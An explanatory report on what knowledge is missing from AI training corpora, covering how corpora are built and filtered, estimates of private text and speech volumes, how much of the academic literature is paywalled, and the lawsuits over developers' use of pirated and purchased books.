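# Knowledge Missing from AI Training Data: Unwritten, Undigitized, Proprietary and Classified

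## What goes into a training corpus, and how can knowledge be missing from it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text and, in doing so, learns much of what the text is about. Its training corpus is the text and other data it learns from. Corpora now contain trillions of tokens, the units in which a model processes text, which average about three quarters of an English word. Most tokens come from public web pages, with smaller amounts from computer code, scientific papers and books.

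Much of what people know never enters a training corpus. Firms keep process documents on their own servers, archives hold paper that nobody has scanned, and an experienced welder may never have had a reason to write down how she judges a seam. Three terms help distinguish these cases. Codified knowledge is recorded in words, numbers, drawings or code. Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not put into words, or cannot. Closed knowledge is codified knowledge that its holder keeps from the public, whether as a trade secret, under government classification or behind a login.

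### How developers build a corpus

Few developers describe their corpora in detail, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on its family of open models, documents the corpus step by step, with counts.

The work starts with crawling, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Like most developers, the institute relied on Common Crawl for this, a free public archive of web pages. It used 104 of the archive's crawls, from mid-2013 to December 2024, which yielded 252.6 billion documents, many of them repeat copies of the same pages.

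A saved page mixes readable text with code, menus and advertisements, so the next step is to extract the text. The choice of software affects how much text ends up in the corpus. *AICC* (2025) reports that after identical filtering, 372 billion tokens remained from one extraction program's output and 317 billion from another's.

Simple rules then removed pages that were very short or very long (about 40 percent of the whole pool), full of symbols, repetitive, or not in English. After that, the institute removed duplicates in three rounds: exact copies, near-copies, and long passages that recur across pages, such as headers and footers.

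| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl archives | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and English-language filters | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| After selection by topic and quality | at most 3.15 billion |

The last row reflects a judgement about quality. A small program called a classifier scored each page by how closely it resembled a set of good examples, mostly chatbot conversations and a collection of plain-language questions and answers. Engineers then decided how often pages in each score band should appear. In the institute's example, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. To set the balance of topics, the engineers trained many tiny models on different mixtures and kept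 the proportions that scored best on a suite of tests. This raised science, mathematics and software far above their natural share of the web. The developer's choice of tests therefore partly determines what counts as good text.

The institute added academic PDFs, code, mathematics pages and Wikipedia to the web text. The cleaned pool came to 9.31 trillion tokens. The models trained on a mixture of 5.93 trillion, with some sources repeated. Code, for instance, went from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mixture. The institute gives the size of its raw material only in documents, but it reused an older collection whose size in tokens is known. *DataComp-LM* (2024) built that collection by extracting the text of every Common Crawl archive from 2013 to 2022, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts it at 240 trillion tokens. The raw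 text behind Olmo 3 included two more years of crawls, so it was almost certainly larger. Roughly one token in thirty, or fewer, reached the cleaned web pool.

Commercial developers also license archives from publishers and buy and scan books, steps that Olmo 3's data collection did not include. The institute's PDF crawler obeyed site owners' instructions and did not go behind paywalls.

Training does not stop with this first and largest stage. The Olmo 3 models next went through 100 billion tokens of selected material, more than half of it synthetic, meaning that other models or programs had generated or reworked it. One such set came from asking a model to turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and another from generating a hundred variants of each of 7,500 mathematics problems. A final stage, which teaches a model to follow instructions and work through problems, used about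 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Commercial developers also pay specialists such as doctors and programmers to write tasks for these later stages. The volumes are tiny beside the web text, yet a specialist can supply something that no website carries, whereas a rewritten Reddit thread mostly rearranges what the crawler had already found. (Mostly, because the model doing the rewriting may bring along things it learned from a corpus that nobody has published.)

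### Five ways for knowledge to be missing

Some knowledge is never put into words. A baker can tell by touch when dough has been kneaded enough, but may be unable to say what she is feeling for. If a novice asks, she will probably have the novice feel the dough.

Other knowledge is written down, but only on paper. The minutes of a village cricket club from the 1960s, for example, sit in a box in somebody's loft. They are missing from the corpus because no one has taken the time to scan them, not because anyone is restricting access.

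A restaurant chain's kitchen manual is already digital, but the chain keeps it on a password-protected staff website. Closed knowledge like this ranges from trivial to valuable. If the manual has commercial value because it is secret, and the chain takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, it is legally a trade secret.

Some public pages are also missing because no crawler has saved them, such as a beekeeping society's notes on local swarms, on a site to which almost nobody links. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work at the Common Crawl Foundation, explain in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* how its crawler misses such pages. The crawler fetches 2 to 3 billion addresses in each monthly round. It caps the number of pages per site and ranks sites by how few links separate them from the rest of the web. Their model has two main quantities: α, the share of pages that survive from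 one round to the next, and c, the share that the crawler samples in each round. A page lasts for α/(1 − α) rounds on average, and the crawler misses it in a fraction 1 − c of them. If nine pages in ten survive each round and the crawler samples three in ten, the average page lasts nine rounds and the crawler misses it in more than six.

When Paris and colleagues fitted the model to Common Crawl's records for 2020 to 2025, one pair of values could not explain the data. They had to split the web into a lasting core of well-linked sites that the crawler always captures and a shifting shell that it captures only sometimes. Their fits describe whole domains within the crawler's reach, so they don't estimate how many pages it has never discovered. Site owners can also use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site, and Common Crawl respects these requests.

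Finally, a developer may collect a document and then discard it. The institute dropped any PDF that was more than 30 percent tables or more than 20 percent numbers, which would probably exclude a hardware supplier's PDF of bolt sizes and tightening torques. That round of filtering, which also removed stray documents in other languages, cut its PDFs from 148 million to 108 million. The rule makes sense for a model that is learning to write prose, but it disproportionately removes documents where engineers record quantities.

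Language filters remove far more. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a web filter that keeps only English and Chinese. Mohri and colleagues applied an English filter alone to raw Common Crawl text and kept 28.2 percent of the tokens. The English filter in the Olmo 3 pipeline removed only 2.4 percent of the pool, but it ran near the end, when other rules had probably removed most non-English pages. Some developers also remove text they consider hazardous.

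A developer can reverse this last kind of absence, since the text is already on its disks, and there is some evidence that doing so would be worthwhile. Mohri and colleagues drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the 240-trillion-token collection and made five filtered versions of it. They then trained models of increasing size on the sample and on each version, for longer and longer. For the smallest models, most of the filtered versions gave better results than the unfiltered sample. For models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), the unfiltered sample eventually gave better results than all five.

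The team estimates that training on the full collection might overtake training on text selected by one standard filter, RefinedWeb, only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb, that is some 700 times the work of passing the whole collection once through a model with a trillion parameters. The team also measured how well a model predicts ordinary text on average. A better average shows that filters discard something useful, but not whether a model would retain one torque figure from one discarded PDF.

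### Missing documents and missing knowledge

It is tempting to count the absent documents and call the total the size of the gap. The removal of duplicates shows why this goes wrong. The institute discarded about two thirds of its remaining web documents as exact copies, and lost next to nothing that a reader would want. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese from the archive Arquivo.pt, reports a fall from 176 billion tokens to 41 billion in its last steps, mainly because the archive's 71 collections overlap. (Near-copies are a little riskier. The institute kept only the latest version of each, so a paragraph that a site owner had since deleted could vanish with the older one.)

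A classified file may also repeat a physics textbook, in which case a model trained on the textbook lacks the file but none of the physics in it. The opposite case is harder to spot, because the document is in the corpus and counting missing documents does not reveal the gap. For example, the manual for an industrial oven may be public and in the corpus but omit the one setting that matters, because the manufacturer considers it a secret or because every operator learns it in the first week.

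Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that omissions of this kind are routine. Researchers publish the experiment that worked but not the failures, programmers document the finished interface but not how they tracked down the bug, and doctors record the diagnosis but not the ones they rejected. They argue that people leave these things out because writing them down takes more effort than it seems to be worth. What they call "implicit knowledge" is therefore narrower than tacit knowledge, which also includes what people could not write down. They cite an estimate that only 5 to 20 percent of an organisation's knowledge exists in documents, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a 2017 book and they offer no measurement of their own.

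But they also argue that conversations, code histories and drafts contain traces of how people reason, and that a model trained on enough of them can pick up habits of problem-solving that no single document states. If they are right, a model can sometimes acquire knowledge that nobody wrote down explicitly. The corpus has to contain those traces, though, and bakers leave fewer of them than programmers do.

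*The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to sort knowledge, into five classes based on what a model must do to reach it. A model can produce direct knowledge at once, such as the capital of France, and can work out deliberative knowledge by reasoning in steps. It has to look up documentary knowledge, such as the official code for acute bronchitis. Institutional knowledge exists only in people's heads, so the model has to ask someone, for example to find out who in a company can get a new product idea approved. Experimental knowledge is not yet known to anyone and takes an experiment to obtain. The paper calls anything outside these classes inaccessible.

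The class a fact belongs to depends on the model. A fact about heart disease counts as documentary for a model that has read little medicine, and as direct or deliberative for one that has read a lot. This is a strength of the scheme, because it treats a gap in the corpus as something a model may be able to fill while it works. The scheme is weaker on missing knowledge because its documentary class covers only text that a search program can readily index. The cricket club's minutes and the restaurant chain's manual are documents, but a model can't search the minutes until someone scans them, or the manual until someone grants access. Asking people doesn't always work either. The baker would willingly answer a question about her dough, but her answer might be of little use. Cooper and colleagues built their scheme to help a model choose its next step in diagnosing a patient, and they didn't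 test whether real questions sort cleanly into the classes.

### Why the gap might matter

The concern about missing knowledge rests on the view that humans became powerful because each generation learned the methods of the last and added a little. No one works out metallurgy or farming alone. On this view, language models inherit human culture by reading, so they inherit only the parts that are in the text. If the text leaves out what people teach in person or keep secret, a model could explain how a chip factory works but be unable to run one.

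People who expect advanced AI to confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, usually assume that it will also bring material power, the ability to produce, build, destroy or control things in the physical world. That power would be harder to gain if the training corpus lacked the working knowledge of factories and arsenals. How much harder is open to dispute, because a model could fill the gaps by reading a firm's files, questioning its engineers and running its own trials.

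## How much private text and speech is there compared with the public web?

Nobody has counted the text in the world's inboxes, chat histories and company drives, so any comparison with the public web has to rely on estimates for both. The web estimate is more reliable and comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI that estimates how much text people have put online and how soon AI developers will use it up.

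### The public web in tokens

The team started with the indexed web, the pages that search engines have catalogued, and used Google's index as a stand-in. They inferred its size from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words of varying rarity and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that accounted for the uncertainty in each input gave a median of 510 trillion.

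| Stock | Median (trillion tokens) | Interval (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 (95%) |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 (95%) |
| "Whole web" | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 (95%) |
| Effective public stock | about 300 | 100 to 1,000 (90%) |

Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at 75 billion distinct addresses, which at 7,000 bytes per page comes to 131 trillion tokens. The DataComp-LM collection has 240 trillion tokens from the same archive, but it also counts repeat copies of pages, which probably explains the difference.

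"Whole web" is a misleading name, because much of it is closed to the public. The team estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, scaled that figure to other years by the number of internet users, and added up the years. The total includes the deep web, which search engines can't reach and which consists largely of closed platforms such as Facebook. Elsewhere the paper reaches about the same total by adding roughly 1,000 trillion tokens each for the indexed web (a high estimate), content platforms and messaging apps. So the 3,100 trillion already includes a guess at a good part of the private text.

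The effective stock is meant to count only text that is useful for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text was good enough to train on, which leaves perhaps 50 to 200 trillion tokens of the indexed web. They then multiplied by roughly three to five, because a model keeps learning from a second or third pass over the same text. The resulting 300 trillion tokens therefore include repeated passes, a detail people often omit when they cite the figure. In *A Stargate for Data*, for instance, the blogger willdepue describes about 300 trillion tokens of "useful public human text". The figure also depends heavily on method. Two years earlier, the same team had put the high-quality stock at about 10 trillion tokens, and most of the increase came from new findings about filtering and repeated passes.

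Documented training corpora are small by comparison. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens and puts Common Crawl at more than 100 trillion, in line with Epoch's figure. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The 20.7 trillion tokens used to train JoyAI-LLM Flash equal about 4 percent of the indexed web. The unpublished corpora used for leading commercial models may be larger.

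### An estimate of the private stock

Villalobos and colleagues base their email estimate on a report of over 300 billion messages a day, or around 100 trillion a year. They assume that one in ten is neither a mass mailing nor a copy, and that each of these has 50 words, which gives 625 trillion tokens a year. They compare this with their estimate for closed platforms, but that estimate covers text accumulated over a decade or so, while the email figure covers a single year. Ten years of email at the same rate would come to 6,250 trillion tokens. One in ten is a guess, however, and if only one message in a hundred is distinct, the ten-year total falls to 625 trillion.

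Messaging is similar in scale. In 2020 the apps that Meta owns, chiefly WhatsApp and Messenger, carried 100 billion messages a day, and the average message in a sample of 6 million from WhatsApp had 5.66 words. The paper converts this to 4.5 tokens, which must be a mistake, since a word averages more than one token. Correcting it to about 7 tokens raises the yearly flow from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion. A low estimate of the total stock is the paper's own figure of a thousand trillion tokens, and a high estimate is ten years at the corrected rate, or about 2,600 trillion. Neither estimate includes other companies' apps, such as WeChat.

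For closed platforms, the team estimated how much text Facebook, Instagram and Twitter hold, with the open platform Reddit as a check, and divided each amount by the platform's share of web traffic. If platforms hold text in proportion to their traffic, all four should give the same total. The totals ranged from 140 trillion tokens (Reddit) to 3,000 trillion (Facebook), with an average of 760 trillion.

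Firms don't publish how much text they hold, so any estimate for company documents rests on an assumption. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* counts more than 360 million companies worldwide. If the average company, including one-person businesses, holds a novel's worth of distinct text (100,000 tokens), the total is 36 trillion tokens. If it holds thirty novels' worth, the total is about 1,100 trillion. Typing speed provides a rough check. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or about 90 trillion tokens. At that speed, they would need about twelve years to produce 1,100 trillion tokens, as would 800 million people each typing for six minutes a day. The actual total could therefore be higher than 1,100 trillion.

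Private source code adds little to the total. The cleaned pool for Olmo 3 contained 137 billion tokens of public code. If there is between one and a hundred times as much private code, it comes to at most 14 trillion tokens. Even a thousand times as much would only be about the size of Common Crawl.

| Category | What the low and high values assume | Low (trillion tokens) | High (trillion tokens) |
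|---|---|---|---|
| Email | ten years; 1% or 10% of messages distinct | 625 | 6,250 |
| Messaging | Epoch's stock; ten years at the corrected rate | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Closed platforms | lowest and highest of four extrapolations | 140 | 3,000 |
| Company documents | 100,000 or 3 million tokens per company | 36 | 1,100 |
| Source code | 1 or 100 times the public code in Olmo 3 | 0.1 | 14 |
| Total | | about 1,800 | about 13,000 |

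Each pair of values comes from changing one or two assumptions, so these are not confidence intervals. Taken at face value, they make the private stock 3.5 to 25 times the median estimate for the indexed web. But Epoch's interval for the web is wide, and its upper end (2,100 trillion) is larger than the low private total.

Email, chat and posts make up more than nine tenths of both totals. Documents and code, which are what people usually mean by proprietary knowledge, come to between a quarter of Common Crawl and twice the indexed web. Email also contains some of a firm's working knowledge, mixed with routine messages such as meeting invitations.

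### Speech

People say far more than they write. Multiplying the average number of words a person speaks in a day by the number of people and the number of tokens per word gives an estimate of how many tokens people speak each day.

The first input, the number of words a person speaks in a day, comes from Matthias Mehl, a psychologist at the University of Arizona, and his colleagues. Volunteers wear a small recorder that switches on at intervals, for example for 30 seconds every 12 minutes, without their knowing exactly when. Researchers transcribe the clips, count the words and scale up to a waking day. In 2007 Mehl's team reported 16,215 words a day for women and 15,669 for men, but the 396 participants were all students and most lived in Austin, Texas. Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, repeated the work on 2,197 people aged 10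 to 94, in 22 samples from the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. Women averaged 13,349 words and men 11,950, and individuals ranged from under 100 words a day to over 120,000.

Mehl gives the new overall average as about 12,700 spoken words a day, compared with 15,900 in 2007. He told Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*, that he first thought the drop was a mistake. When he and Valeria Pfeifer ordered the samples by date, they found that daily spoken words fell by 338 a year from 2005 to 2019. The samples also differ in other ways (one consists of new fathers, another of people going through a divorce), so the trend is less certain than the average.

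If eight billion people each speak 12,700 words a day, they produce about 102 trillion words, or 135 trillion tokens at Our World in Data's rate of four tokens to three words. Leaving out one person in ten, to allow for small children, lowers this to 122 trillion, while using the 2007 average for words per person raises it to 170 trillion. Each of these estimates is roughly one Common Crawl a day. At 135 trillion tokens a day, a year of speech comes to about 49,000 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times the indexed web.

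Mehl says he wouldn't extend his findings to the whole world, because all the samples come from Western societies. But if the world average were half as high, people would still take only two days, instead of one, to speak as much text as a Common Crawl contains. Other languages also split into tokens differently from English, but the uncertainty this adds is similarly minor.

Almost none of this speech is recorded, and the recordings researchers do make can be closed to the public. Tidwell and colleagues published their word counts but withheld the recordings and transcripts to protect the participants' privacy. Most of this speech is presumably small talk and household arrangements, but the same conversations can include useful information that isn't written down. A nurse handing over a ward, for example, may tell her replacement things about a patient that aren't in any chart.

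### Why counts in bytes mislead

Much bigger ratios come from counting bytes. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for using data its owners keep private, estimates that AI has trained, evaluated and deployed on less than 0.01 percent of all data. It puts the remainder at more than 180 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, gives the reported size of training sets as a few hundred terabytes. On these figures, both "less than 0.01 percent" and "a million times" greatly understate the gap, since 180 zettabytes is about 600 million times 300 terabytes.

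But hardly any of those bytes are text. At 4 bytes per token, the high estimate of the private stock, 13,000 trillion tokens, would fill 52 petabytes (thousands of terabytes), or one part in 3.5 million of OpenMined's total. A year of everything everybody says, typed out, would fill about 200 petabytes, or one part in 900,000. The conversion rate adds little error. *The Commercial Tax* (2026), a comparison of document-search models, measured about 1.27 million tokens in 5.64 megabytes of text, or 4.4 bytes per token.

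Video and sound account for much of the difference. Shakespeare's plays and poems take up 5 megabytes, about as much as eight seconds of streamed high-definition video, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Racing Toward Yottabyte Information*. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as equivalent to about 30 tokens of text, so those eight seconds equal about 240 tokens, while Shakespeare's works contain more than a million. Recorded speech also takes up far more space than the same words in text. One person's 12,700 words make about 70 kilobytes of text. They take a little over an hour and a half to say, and a high-fidelity recording of them takes up about a gigabyte, some 14,000 times as much. The recording adds tone of voice and background noise, but no words. Even a web page, with its code, is 10 to 20 times larger than its plain text.

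Machines produce a large part of the rest. Miessler's *AI Has the Opposite Data Problem* cites market researchers' estimates that the world produces 149 zettabytes of new data a year, that connected devices alone generate 79 of those, and that nobody ever views 95 to 99 percent of surveillance footage. These figures are second-hand and rough, but if they are close to right, more than half of all new data comes from devices such as meters and cameras. Some of this data is valuable. A factory's sensor logs, for example, may contain information about a process that its engineers never wrote down. But a language model can't learn much from the logs without knowing what each sensor measured and what the operators were trying to do.

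Totals of this kind also include copies. The best-known series, from the research firm IDC, counts data "created, captured, or replicated" in a year, and a 2018 report put the total at 33 zettabytes. OpenMined's figure of 180 zettabytes is probably based on this series. If a manager emails a 5-megabyte report to 20 colleagues and the company keeps 30 nightly backups of every mailbox, the report takes up 3 gigabytes, though its contents haven't changed.

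Comparing a bank's petabytes with a model's training set, as people often do, is misleading for the same reasons. If a bank with 200,000 employees held 100 petabytes of data and all of it were text, each employee would have written about 90 billion words, which would take more than 4,000 years of nonstop typing at 40 words a minute. A bank's data is mostly transaction tables, recorded calls, scanned forms and backups. The transaction tables are very useful for detecting fraud, but they contain few sentences.

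### Measuring what is new

Token counts are fairly good evidence that developers would still run short of text even if they could use everything, including private text. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, developers would use up the effective public stock in about 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Adding closed platforms and messaging apps would delay this by only about a year and a half. The team also doubted that developers would get this material, because using it would violate people's privacy and invite lawsuits, and because rival companies each hold a part. They thought it was probably of lower quality, too. Access to company files is a different matter, since a firm can decide to sell its own.

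A token count, like a count of documents or classified pages, is a poor guide to how much knowledge is missing. A twelve-page recipe for one step in making a chip is about 8,000 tokens long, and by Epoch's estimate a year of the world's email is nearly 80 billion times as long.

Some private text duplicates public text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested how much a set of models had memorised from the energy company Enron's emails, which were in their training corpus. For comparison, the researchers needed emails the models had not seen, so they used a 2007 collection made for testing spam filters. Many of its non-spam messages were news digests that reproduced whole articles, which Common Crawl very probably also holds. The researchers filtered these out and kept 2,000 other messages. An old test collection can't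 show what proportion of today's email is duplicated this way, but a count of private tokens would include all of these digests.

A better measure would be the share of private text that tells a reader something public text does not. If each category has volume V and share u, the missing amount is the sum of V × u over all categories. With invented shares of one new token in 10,000 for email and one in ten for company documents, the high estimates give about 0.6 trillion new tokens in email and 110 trillion in documents, although the volume of email is nearly six times larger.

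Estimating u is the hard part. One method is to measure how badly a model trained on public text predicts a private document. This overestimates u because the model can't predict phone numbers, typing errors or plans for an office party. It can also underestimate u. If a firm's procedure matches the textbook except for one temperature, the model predicts nearly all of it, but that temperature may be the only thing the firm needs to keep secret.

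Testing whether a model can answer questions about the documents would work better. A firm could draw documents at random, since engineers who chose them would probably pick the secret ones. The engineers could then write questions about the parts they rely on in their work, and the firm could ask a model those questions first without the documents and then with them. Questions that the model answers correctly only with the documents would point to knowledge it lacked. Some of those answers would still be public facts that the model had failed to retain, so the firm would also have to let it search the web on the first attempt. Each firm would need to run the test on its own files, but it could publish the scores without the documents, much as Tidwell and colleagues published word counts without transcripts.

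## Do models read paywalled papers and copyrighted books?

Unlike inboxes and company files, journal papers and books in print are available to anyone who pays for them. The obstacles for an AI developer are price, copyright and the work of collecting millions of items from thousands of sellers. Some developers downloaded pirated copies instead, and much of the public evidence about what they collected comes from the lawsuits that followed.

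### How many papers are free to read

A paper is open access if anyone can read it online without paying. In gold open access, the publisher makes the final version free immediately and permanently. In green open access, the authors post a copy in a public repository. Bronze papers are free on the publisher's site but have no open licence, so the publisher can end free access.

The *OA Dashboard* from STM, the trade association of academic publishers, covers 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers from 2025. Gold open access accounted for 44 percent of them, and green and bronze for about 3 percent each. The remaining half or so were open only to subscribers.

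The older literature is more closed. *Discoverability matters* (Maddi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) counts 194 million research articles in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, of which 138 million (71 percent) are closed. *Funders' open access mandates* (Céspedes, Hare and colleagues, 2026) examines 28.8 million papers published since 2009 in journals covered by Web of Science, a commercial index. About 75 percent of articles were closed until 2020, after which openness rose in every field, most in biomedicine.

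The US government's science statistics office, NCSES, puts the closed share much lower, at 58 percent in 2003 and 45 percent in 2022. The two sources probably cover different journals and classify papers by different rules. Timing can't explain the difference, because Céspedes and colleagues recorded each paper's status as of 2025, and copies that authors posted years late should have lowered their figure. The closed share for a year such as 2019 is uncertain by 20 percentage points or more.

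The number of closed articles published each year has grown even as their share of all articles has fallen. It rose by 112 percent between 2003 and 2022, by the NCSES count. STM's *Uptake of Open Access (OA)* shows a rise of 18 percent between 2014 and 2024, and links the most recent growth to rising output from countries such as China and India, where fewer authors choose open access.

The field matters about as much as the year. These shares follow from the paper counts in *Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?* (2024):

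| Field | Papers counted | Closed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 159,042 | 71 |
| Chemistry | 178,741 | 70 |
| Environment and ecology | 59,057 | 60 |
| Physics | 102,638 | 50 |
| Clinical medicine | 282,888 | 50 |
| Biology and biochemistry | 69,339 | 46 |

Physicists have posted preprints, free versions of their papers, since the early 1990s, and the US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to deposit their papers since 2008. Astronomers go furthest. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) found that 80.5 percent of a large sample of papers were open. Engineers and chemists have no habit or mandate as strong. *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024) reports that engineering and technology papers were still mostly closed in 2020, by which time most humanities papers were open. So a crawler is least likely to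 reach papers in the fields closest to making things. OpenAlex also misses many journals in these fields. According to *Beyond openness* (2025), it includes only 152 of the 446 Chinese journals on industrial technology in the Wanfang database.

The closed literature is small when measured in tokens. If the average article is 10,000 tokens long, the 138 million closed articles in OpenAlex contain about 1.4 trillion. That is less than 0.3 percent of Epoch's median estimate for the indexed web, though it is about 15 percent of the cleaned pool for Olmo 3. A developer that obtained all of it could easily fit it into a training set.

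### How developers got the books

Almost all books in print are sold with no free version comparable to a paper's preprint, so a crawler finds reviews, previews and summaries but rarely the full text. To train on the books themselves, a developer has to pirate, buy or license them.

The most detailed account of how one company obtained copyrighted books is the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Three authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early 2021, one of its founders downloaded Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books. That June, he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a shadow library (a website that distributes copyrighted books and papers without permission). The company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror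 in July 2022.

These figures include many duplicate copies. Anthropic held five pirated copies of one novel by Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff. Even if all seven million copies had been different books, they would be about 5% of the 130 million titles ever published, by Google's 2010 estimate. At 100,000 tokens each, they would total about 700 billion tokens.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". His team spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages into searchable files and threw the paper away.

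Anthropic did not train on every book in its library. Engineers tested which subsets improved the models, and the two selections of scanned books that the court describes were each only a fraction of the total. Anthropic resisted putting a full list on the record. According to the order, the company came to value books mainly as examples of good writing, with well-organised analysis and compelling stories. Selecting on that basis would probably favour popular histories over handbooks of pipe fittings.

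Meta, which makes the Llama models, also used shadow libraries. PC Gamer's *Meta's latest legal wheeze* quotes a filing in which Meta's lawyers explain that Anna's Archive, a site that gathers the contents of other shadow libraries, offered its datasets in bulk only through torrents. Anyone downloading a torrent also passes pieces of the file on to other users. The archive also holds papers from Sci-Hub, the best-known shadow library for journal articles, but the filing concerns books, so the evidence that developers trained on pirated papers is thinner than it is for books, even though the files were equally easy to get.

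Instead of buying texts, a company can lawfully license them. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences in spring 2024 and then let the conversations lapse, but other companies did sign deals. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, told investors that year that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million for access to its content. Wiley reported $23 million from its first deal of this kind. HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 a title for a three-year licence, with the same amount going to the publisher. The academic deals are blanket payments for large catalogues, and neither publisher released the full terms, so a price per paper can't be calculated from them.

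Publishers are also suing the shadow libraries that supply pirated books. In November 2026 a New York judge ordered one of them, WeLib, to pay 13 publishers $19.5 million and told internet providers to disable its addresses, according to Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib*. The site's operators never defended the case, so the publishers are unlikely to collect the money.

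### What the courts decided about training

US copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use. Judges weigh four factors, and the two that usually decide the case are whether the use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original.

Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the authors' books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He also allowed the scanning, on the separate ground that Anthropic had only replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled that training was fair use, but for a much narrower reason. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found Meta's use highly transformative and that the thirteen authors had offered no evidence of market harm. He also warned that other authors might win by showing that AI-written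 books were diluting the market for theirs.

The first appeal ruling, by contrast, went against the AI developer, though on unusual facts. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine for lawyers. It used about 25,000 training memos that a contractor had written from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are editors' short summaries of each point of law in a judgment. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that ROSS's use of the memos was not fair use. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* stresses that the product competed directly with Westlaw and returned existing passages instead of writing new ones, and that the judges did not decide how fair use applies to generative models. But headnotes are a good example of valuable closed text. Anyone can read the judgments for free, but Thomson Reuters sells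 its editors' expert summaries of them and had refused to sell them to ROSS.

The courts also disagree about lost licence fees, which matters more for academic publishers than any single verdict. The Third Circuit counted harm to a developing market for headnotes as training data. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that this is hard to reconcile with the California rulings. Chhabria thought the argument circular, because if a court counts the fee a copier might have paid as market harm, every unlicensed use causes harm by definition and the owner always wins on that factor. Alsup held that copyright law didn't entitle authors to that market in any case. The Authors Guild's *Mixed decision in Anthropic AI case* objects that he treated the market as hypothetical when it already existed.

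Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan may be the next to take a side. He is handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the New York Times and the Authors Guild, and both sides asked him in September 2026 to decide the fair-use question without a trial. He accepted 56 outside briefs on November 6, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In one, the Copyright Alliance (2026) makes the licensing-market argument and adds that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use.

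### What they decided about piracy

Alsup ruled separately that keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent general-purpose library was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with them. Facing a trial over damages, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The damages could have run into the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

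Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Under the terms set out in the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the owners of about 482,000 listed works receive roughly $3,000 per work before fees. Rights holders had claimed 91.3 percent of the works by April, and those who opted out held only 1,802. The list leaves out duplicates and books without a timely US copyright registration, so the number of listed works is far smaller than the number of pirated copies.

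The settlement covers only past copying of the listed works. It doesn't license future use or release claims over what Claude writes. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to Thubron, in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. No appeal court will review Alsup's rulings, so they don't bind other judges.

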